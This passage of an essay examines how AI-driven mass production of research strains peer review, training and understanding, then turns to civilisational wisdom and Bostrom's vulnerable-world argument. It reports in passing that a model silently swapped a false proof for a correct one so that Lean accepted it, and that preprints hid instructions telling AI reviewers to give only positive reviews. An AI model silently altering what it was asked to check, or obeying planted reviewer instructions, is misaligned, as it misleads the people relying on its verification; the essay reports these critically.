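Du and Chung gave the agents two further questions with no paper to compare against. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's lists of numbers picks up an unrelated preference, such as a liking for cats. The agents found that the preference passed on best when training could adjust a moderate number of values in the model, and less well when it could adjust more. A human team had reported the same pattern, after the agents' training data ended. The agents also restored a preference that had failed to pass on by training only the model's early layers, which Du and Chung believe is new. This worked for all five animals tested. In July 2026, Lawrence Feng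 showed that the pattern found by both the agents and the human team disappears with enough data and a training speed chosen separately for each setting.

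## What mass production does to review, training and understanding

Hardly any scientist has the job of rechecking other people's results the way Feng rechecked the agents' finding. Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science at the University of Leeds, tried to explain in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971) how research had stayed mostly reliable without inspectors. He described research as a craft, in which scientists learn from their teachers which mistakes to look out for and how much evidence is enough. Only someone with similar training can tell whether they have taken enough care. In a small field everyone knows whose measurements to trust, and people work carefully because they want the respect of colleagues who would notice careless work.

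Ravetz thought that industrial scale weakens these ties. When research needs expensive equipment, scientists have to win contracts, often from officials who can't judge the work and so count papers instead. The head of a large laboratory becomes a manager with no time to look at anyone's data. Ravetz expected more shoddy research and doubted that written rules could prevent it.

Later experience supports his view of counting papers. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, many of them from paper mills, businesses that manufacture articles for scientists who need publications. But craft standards can also fail in small groups. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments, most of them from ordinary university laboratories. Statistically significant effects were reported in 97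 per cent of the originals and 36 per cent of the repeats.

Ravetz's doubts about formal checks have held up less well. The Human Genome Project held twenty centres to the same error rate. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a fake gravitational-wave signal to their detectors' data, and hundreds of colleagues analysed it for months and drafted a paper before they learned it wasn't real. So a large organisation can replace personal trust with formal checks, as long as someone can specify what a good result looks like and will spend the time checking for it.

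### The limit that human work sets

In a mostly automated project, that time soon becomes the largest part of the total. Suppose people keep a share *h* of the work, and machines do the rest *s* times faster than before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Amdahl's law also applies when the machines take some time to do their work. In a 100-day project, people might spend 5 days checking results. If machines do the other 95 days' work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.9 days, and the whole project takes 6.9 days, which is about 14.5 times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines, the 5 days of checking would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 20 times.

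A manager who wants to go faster can buy better machines or reduce the checking:

| Change | *h* | *s* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50 | 14.5 |
| Machines work twice as fast | 5% | 100 | 16.8 |
| Machines take over half the checking | 2.5% | 50 | 22.5 |
| Machines take over all the checking | 0% | 50 | 50 |

Before automation, skipping half the checks would have saved 2.5 days out of 100, which was hardly worth the risk. Now it saves 2.5 days out of 6.9, more than a third. A laboratory that checks properly will lose races to one that doesn't, even if nobody at either is more careless by nature than before.

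The formula describes one project at a time. A field can also hire more reviewers, but each takes years to train and, at five days per project, can check only about 44 projects in a working year of 220 days. The human share can also grow, because machine-made results may be harder to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more on formalising and verifying it. Nearly two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

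Reviewers already seem to skip checks. Stevance's *Computers can help us to do science* describes how NeurIPS accepted papers with more than 100 citations that language models had invented. The conference's board replied that wrong references in 1.1 per cent of papers didn't necessarily invalidate their content. That's true, but an invented reference is one of the easiest faults to catch, and reviewers who missed it may have missed harder ones too.

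### Sorting ten thousand results

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 results and 1 per cent of them matter. A reviewer judges each one and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the result matters. The reviewer flags 90 of the 100 results that matter and 990 of the 9,900 that don't, so only one in twelve of the flagged results matters.

The proportion would be the same for 100 results, but the reviewer would flag only about eleven. A field can follow up eleven results to find one good one, but it may not be able to follow up 1,080.

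A reviewer who got better at spotting important results would hardly help. Flagging 99 of the 100 instead of 90 would raise the share of flagged results that are important from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the unimportant results instead of 10 per cent would raise that share from 8.3 to 48 per cent. With so many unimportant results, an easy and reliable way to reject them would help far more.

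### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put hundreds of machine-written proofs online, which left mathematicians with the problem of sorting them. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the work it judged significant enough: 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The guide to the abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages.

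Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought seven were of note. If that proportion held throughout the release, about 168 manuscripts would matter, and the reviewer in the example would flag 207, of which 152 would matter. The release was therefore much easier to sort than the imaginary 10,000, because OpenAI had chosen well-known problems and left out the model's failures. The difficulty was that each manuscript took so long to read, and one of the most important is 199 pages long.

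The papers were also harder to read than usual because many were badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said he would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor. That is usually a safe decision, since an unreadable proof from a stranger is nearly always wrong. This rule of thumb is the kind of craft knowledge Ravetz had in mind, and it fails when a machine writes correct proofs badly.

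Earlier in the year, AI models had a poor record of producing correct proofs. In February, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. When the team tried the problems on leading public models, the models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the correctness of its own attempts was hard to establish without experts.

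The October results look far better. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of them to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Within a day of publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, after finding the faults in its own audit. It told Retraction Watch that it had released about half the results without full verification (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

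The sign error in one paper also invalidated two others that used the same construction. This is a particular risk when a machine publishes hundreds of papers at once, because they may depend on one another. The release includes a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues explain that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

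Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Reviewers could then see which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on and check claims about similar problems first.

### What a proof checker settles

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof that makes no unproven assumptions, the formal statement is almost certainly a theorem. The sorting example lacked such an easy and reliable filter. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had been checked in Lean.

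Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant, though this can be quick. One result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker "quasi-Riemann" result that none has a real part above 7/8, and the Lean version of that statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release as a whole matched the original problems.

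A formal proof also doesn't show that the paper it accompanies is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. Astra silently replaced this with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took the Lean check as a check of the original proof would have thought that proof was correct.

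Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and gets its bound by a different method. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI answered, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

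They also prove that no algorithm can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But this result concerns the worst possible texts, and a careful author can remove an ambiguity once someone points it out.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had instead found existing papers that the list's keeper had missed. Scientific American reported that experts had a milder complaint about Astra's August 2026 results, two of which used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

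The quasi-Riemann result has fared best since the release. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an outside programmer repeated the Lean check and that human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October. Few of the other results have had that much attention.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had produced the proof with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Two groups of Lean specialists declared it correct the next day, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* recounts. They had checked that the formal statement matched Riemann's and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Checking has nearly kept up with production for formal proofs, but most of science has nothing like Lean. No program can certify a claim about a leukaemia drug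 overnight.

### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI were publishing more long before these proofs appeared, and this went with a narrowing of topics. Hao and colleagues measured the narrowing in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). They used a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts. They then represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how widely samples of papers with and without AI spread out.

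Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. Hao and colleagues interpret the fall in engagement between scientists as a sign that AI helps automate established fields more than it helps open new ones.

Productive, well-funded scientists probably adopt AI sooner, so a scientist who started using it tomorrow shouldn't expect to triple their output. The narrowing is also less alarming than it sounds, because it was measured in equal-sized samples of papers. If AI users publish three times as many papers, their combined work could still cover more ground than before, even if each sample spreads about 5 per cent less.

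*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on novelty and on short-term and long-term citations, but that the benefit depends heavily on how researchers use AI. Papers that adapted AI to their field, instead of simply importing a tool, scored highest for new subject matter. Both studies could be right, because a thousand papers that each apply a new method to the same protein database might all be novel and still crowd together. Funders would notice the novelty in each application but would have to compare applications to see the crowding.

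### Learning judgement without the routine work

The 1.37 years could mean that scientists who use AI learn faster, or that they skip part of the training in which earlier scientists acquired their judgement. On Polanyi's account, an apprentice working alongside a master picks up the master's unstated rules, and most of what a beginner does in a laboratory is routine.

Supervisors now have less reason to hand out that work. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, says that in his area the best models are "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In one day with GPT-5.5 Pro, he did routine work that would once have taken weeks. He gained a good deal because he already knew what to ask for and how to tell when an answer was wrong. A first-year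 student using the same model might get the same answers without learning to do either.

Experiments on other learners suggest that the worry is reasonable. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. But the quiz tested knowledge of a library straight after the task. Nobody has followed research students for long enough to see whether AI weakens their judgement of what to study or when to stop.

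Defenders of automation can point out that science has lost routine work before. Working out the structure of one protein could once fill a whole doctorate, whereas students now start with a predicted structure and study what the protein does. They still learn judgement, but at a later stage of the work. This argument is good as long as machines only carry out the experiments. It is weaker if machines also choose them, which they now do well where results can be scored quickly, because beginners may then have no later stage to move to.

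The loss would also appear slowly. Suppose scientific careers last 35 years and a field's experts are evenly spread across that age range. If the field trained nobody for ten years, it would lose only about 29 per cent of its experts, while the savings on students would show in the first year's accounts. Those lost would include many of the people able to review the machines' work.

Students may also find it harder to get a problem of their own. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project has matured. Mathematicians would have good reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Doctoral students would be among the first to suffer, because a thesis problem takes years and a supervisor usually discusses it openly.

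### Results that nobody understands

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists could produce more while understanding less. They were especially worried that scientists wouldn't notice. People often mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have. When psychologists ask people to rate how well they understand a zip or a flush toilet, and then to explain how it works, most lower their rating. Messeri and Crockett argue that an AI tool could give scientists the same illusion about a theory. They add that scientists could believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones the tool can test. Scientists could also believe the tool has no point of view when it reflects the views of its makers and those in its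 data.

Their article draws on earlier psychology and social science and doesn't test scientists who use AI. Two later essays give examples. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, Walker (2025) observes that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining how they fold. It works well for the twenty or so amino acids common in life on Earth, but the data needed to study proteins made from the hundreds found in meteorites don't exist. Stevance, an astrophysicist, uses the term "intellectual debt" for the specialised knowledge needed to understand all of a method's caveats. She relies on software to search for exploding stars, because comparing one night's images by eye would take her a year, but she advises colleagues to use the simplest tool that works.

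People have always relied on results they didn't understand, sometimes with little harm. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, but patients lost little by the delay because it did relieve their pain. Ignorance matters more in cases like Walker's example. Someone who has only a pattern can use it where it has held so far, but knowing why it holds often lets people tell where it will stop.

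In pure mathematics, the explanation is much of what people want. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said of the Riemann proof that establishing a theorem isn't the same as explaining why it is true. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably understand very little by the end.

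William Thurston had a similar effect on the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He recalled in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that in the 1970s he proved theorems about them faster than others could absorb them. Within a few years most people had left the subject, and mathematicians were advising students not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought there was plenty left to do, but he had explained too little of his way of thinking. When he moved on to three-dimensional geometry, he put much more effort into teaching the background, and that field grew. His experience suggests that solving problems quickly does less damage to a field than failing to explain the thinking behind the solutions.

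### Machines as explainers, teachers and reviewers

AI systems could do some of this teaching and explaining. People have also learned from at least some AI proofs. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since 1946, and within a week human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder reports. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that people had already considered. The Riemann proof struck him at first glance as completely different, so it may be much harder to understand.

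The evidence on teaching with AI is fairly encouraging, as long as the system teaches instead of doing the work. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers did even better in practice, and about as well as students without AI on the exam. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025), Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. Neither study tested whether AI can teach research judgement.

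AI systems have also helped reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at a large machine-learning conference in which a system suggested improvements to people's reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to compare the Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code, and in under four minutes it found the discrepancy between four derivatives and five. They had told it which passage they suspected, so a reviewer without that hint might have had less success.

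A model that reviews alone is harder to trust. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, but if it assumed that famous open problems are still open, it would have given the same answer to a correct proof. Authors can also try to cheat an automated reviewer. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with hidden instructions to AI systems, including instructions to give only positive reviews.

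A reliable AI reviewer would lower *h*, the share of the work that people keep. If *h* fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and *s* stayed at 50, research would run about 34 times faster than before automation, instead of 14.5 times. A laboratory could use the hours it saved to explain its results, but the competition that discourages checking would push it to start more projects instead.

When OpenAI announced further results in late October, it asked outside experts to explain them and said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, so that the experts would get credit for what they wrote, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The scientists who had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be, agreed to help examine a claimed disproof of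 it. Offering credit gives skilled people a reason to do this slow work, but it also concentrates the work on very few of them. A committee of five physicists is in charge of a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and is keeping it private until its members are convinced that it is correct.

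## Whether a civilisation's wisdom can keep pace with its discoveries

Reviewers can take a year to check a proof about particle physics without hurting anyone. But somebody may use a new fuel, drug or weapon long before anyone understands its effects. Society then has to decide whether it wants the invention at all, and checking the research can't settle that question.

### What civilisational wisdom is

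Civilisational wisdom is a society's ability to choose good ends, foresee consequences, hold back when needed and correct its errors. It differs from knowledge, intelligence and research taste, and the Manhattan Project had plenty of all three. Its physicists knew that a splitting nucleus releases energy. They were intelligent enough to design a bomb that squeezed plutonium evenly from every side, and they had the research taste to see from Segrè's measurement that the gun design would not work for plutonium. None of this settled whether to build the bomb, whether to drop it on a city, or how to live with other countries that had one.

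A society can contain many wise people and still act foolishly if the people with power don't listen to them. It can also correct its mistakes fairly well without any wise people if it has free newspapers, honest courts and governments that sometimes lose elections.

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell thinks universities are partly to blame for the shortage of wisdom. *The Menace of Science without Civilization* (Maxwell, 2012) defines wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others. He says humanity has two great problems of learning: learning about the universe and learning how to make progress towards a good world. Scientists found a method for the first in the seventeenth century, but nobody has found one for the second. Solving only the first has given people far more power to act without helping them act more wisely.

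His criticism of universities rests on four simple rules for solving problems:

1. State the problem, and keep improving the statement.
2. Propose solutions and criticise them.
3. Break a hard problem into easier, specialised ones.
4. Keep the specialised work and the basic problem in touch with each other.

Maxwell thinks universities follow the third rule superbly and neglect the rest. He thinks the basic problems are about how to live, such as how to avoid war, but that academics who propose and criticise answers to them work at the margins. Britain, he says, spent about 30 per cent of its research and development budget on the military, and America spent more than 50 per cent. He wants universities to become a kind of people's civil service that helps the public work out what its problems are and what to do about them.

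In *Can the World Learn Wisdom?*, Maxwell (2021) proposes that societies keep their vague aims and revise their specific ones as they learn, as physicists have done with their assumptions. Physicists have kept one vague assumption, that the universe has some unified order, while their more specific assumptions have changed from billiard-ball atoms to fields to strings.

Maxwell's method should work best where people already agree on what counts as failure. Physicists usually come to agree that a theory has failed, but two people can look at the same figures for a drug policy and disagree about whether it failed, because one wants less addiction and the other wants fewer people in prison.

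He also remarks that lack of wisdom mattered less before modern science, when people couldn't do so much damage. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) bases a warning on this point in *The Precipice*. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined planet after planet where intelligent creatures discover science and soon have the means to destroy themselves. Some civilisations place limits on what may be done and survive this "time of perils", while others perish. Ord believes that we entered such a period with the atomic bomb, and that our wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".

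Neither Sagan nor Ord measures wisdom, and Ord's judgement may be too harsh. Since 1800 most societies have abolished slavery, and many have given women the vote. But Ord also has an argument that doesn't depend on how much wisdom has grown. He is concerned with existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Societies mostly learn by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that leaves no survivors, so only foresight and restraint can help against such risks.

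### Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and leaded petrol

Many people foresaw the nuclear arms race. In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists on the Manhattan Project warned the American government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would help to start it. The government went ahead, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but few besides Joseph Rotblat left when that reason disappeared.

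Governments have done better at restraint. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, only nine states have them, and the superpowers have dismantled most of the 70,000 or so warheads that existed at the peak. But some of this was luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no radio contact, thought war might have begun, and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. According to Ord, the political officer agreed, and on any of the other three submarines in the group that would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Savitsky might have changed his mind anyway, but the outcome may have depended on which submarine Arkhipov had boarded.

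Biologists handled recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, much more deliberately. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as no evidence of danger appeared. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by bacteria.

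The Asilomar process combined foresight, restraint and correction in under a decade, with little sacrifice. It dealt much less well with what the research should be for, because the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and nearly everyone invited was a scientist. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly anyone had a financial stake in them yet. In 1939 Leo Szilard had asked physicists to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a single refusal defeated the plan when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

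Leaded petrol was handled badly at almost every stage, though the mistake was eventually corrected. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. It went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the compound. At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A committee then examined garage workers and drivers for a few months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years. America began to cut the lead in its petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country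 to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans then living by a total of 824 million points, an average of between two and three points each.

The case of leaded petrol is also evidence against part of Maxwell's diagnosis. An academic had publicly and correctly stated the problem, and there were other ways to stop engine knock, including alcohol. But America in 1925 had no way to make a profitable industry prove that its product was safe.

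### The argument from pace

People have enough trouble with new technologies at the present rate. If automated research produces them faster and governments respond no faster, more of them will be in use before society has dealt with them. A formula from the study of queues gives the number of open cases:

unresolved cases = arrival rate × response time

Suppose one discovery a year needs a public response, and each response takes five years, the time Congress took to ban genetic discrimination after the Human Genome Project ended. Five cases would then be open at any time. With ten such discoveries a year, fifty would be open, and society would have to settle each case in six months to get back to five.

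The formula takes the response time as given, but officials with fifty cases will probably take longer over each than officials with five. There may also be a limit to how many they can settle in a year. If a legislature can settle four cases a year and ten arrive, the backlog grows by six every year and never levels off.

Response times have varied widely in the past. One could date these cases differently, but the order would probably be the same:

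| Technology | Serious warning | Major response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Henderson, 1925 | American limits on lead, 1973 | 48 |
| Nuclear weapons | Franck and colleagues, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Recombinant DNA | Letter from a scientific meeting, 1973 | American guidelines, 1976 | 3 |

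The delay in responding to a danger also includes the years before anyone gives a warning. Midgley's team introduced CFCs as a safe refrigerant around 1930, more than four decades before Molina and Rowland saw the danger. If the time to a warning depends on research, AI could shorten it. The time from warning to response depends more on who has to agree and what they could lose, and faster research does little to change either.

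How far might discovery speed up? MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it likely that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from a standard model of economic growth:

rate of technological progress = *α* × *S*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another, and *β* at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Making progress ten times faster immediately takes about 21.5 times as many researchers, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up that rate for ten years as ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers must then grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29. Altogether, research effort has to grow about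 600-fold in a decade.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so people alone would need more than 160 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025. In their conservative scenario, once AI effort matches the human total, it grows only fivefold a year, which is still a ten-millionfold increase over a decade. In the model, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

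The model treats thinking as the only input to research, but MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and drug trials will hold research back. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or medicine. The speed-ups measured so far are also far smaller than tenfold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was a doubling in a year, in software research, where trials take minutes. A tenfold speed-up across all technology is therefore a forecast that involves a good deal of guesswork. But the argument from pace still applies if research only doubles in speed, because doubling the arrivals in the queue doubles the open cases.

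MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, the first test of a nuclear bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to change his captain's mind. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

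Automating research may speed up discovery more than human judgement, because people still need time to sleep, argue and change their minds, and institutions still follow fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would run faster but turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology developed as it did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a small example of institutional delay, they cite the American drug regulator, which in 2020 held its public meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

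That example partly counts against them, though. A month is very quick for a drug regulator, and the officials managed it because they knew thousands of people were dying every week. Institutions can hurry when a threat is obvious to everyone, but they can't treat fifty things as emergencies at once, and leaded petrol never looked like an emergency.

### Bostrom's urn

The argument so far assumes that society can eventually deal with any unresolved case. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if one couldn't wait. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through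 luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only governments could produce, but nobody knew that in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading it. A ban on nuclear physics would have led every dismissed student to guess at the reason. Sooner or later the method would have got out, and anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

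Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a halving of global output for more than ten years.

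Besides a weapon that anyone can make, a black ball could be a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever great power strikes first. It could also be a convenience that does a little harm with each use, if billions of people have reason to use it. Or everyone might miscalculate a technology's effects, as American scientists did in 1954 when a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about six megatons yielded fifteen.

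If each discovery drawn from the urn has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* discoveries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 100 discoveries and 63 per cent for 1,000. So a risk that a reasonable person might accept for each discovery becomes unacceptable when automation greatly increases the number of discoveries.

The 0.1 per cent is made up, and the calculation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the draws are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that the urn contains no black balls, and a 10 per cent chance that one ball in a hundred is black. The risk of the first draw is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk over 1,000 draws is only 10 per cent, because the urn probably has no black balls to draw. People who disagree about whether the world is vulnerable are disagreeing about something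 like whether the urn contains black balls, and a long run of harmless discoveries would be some evidence that it doesn't.

The second assumption is that protection never improves. If vaccines, monitoring and treaties made each discovery 1 per cent less dangerous than the one before, the total risk would not rise above 9.5 per cent, however many discoveries there were. Bostrom allows for such improvement, writing of vulnerabilities that open and later close. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

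Bostrom's own general remedies are drastic, because persuading people to be nicer would hardly help if a technology let any one person destroy a city. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take ten such people to bring about a catastrophe or a hundred thousand. That range spans four factors of ten, and halving the number covers less than a third of one factor. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would need extremely effective policing and surveillance, and much stronger global government. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. They are serious enough that a permanent surveillance state might itself be one of the disasters that Ord fears, a failed world that cannot recover.

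### Risk per discovery and risk per year

A thousand draws from the urn carry the same 63 per cent risk whether they take ten years or a thousand. On this picture, going slowly only postpones disaster unless people use the extra time to make themselves safer.

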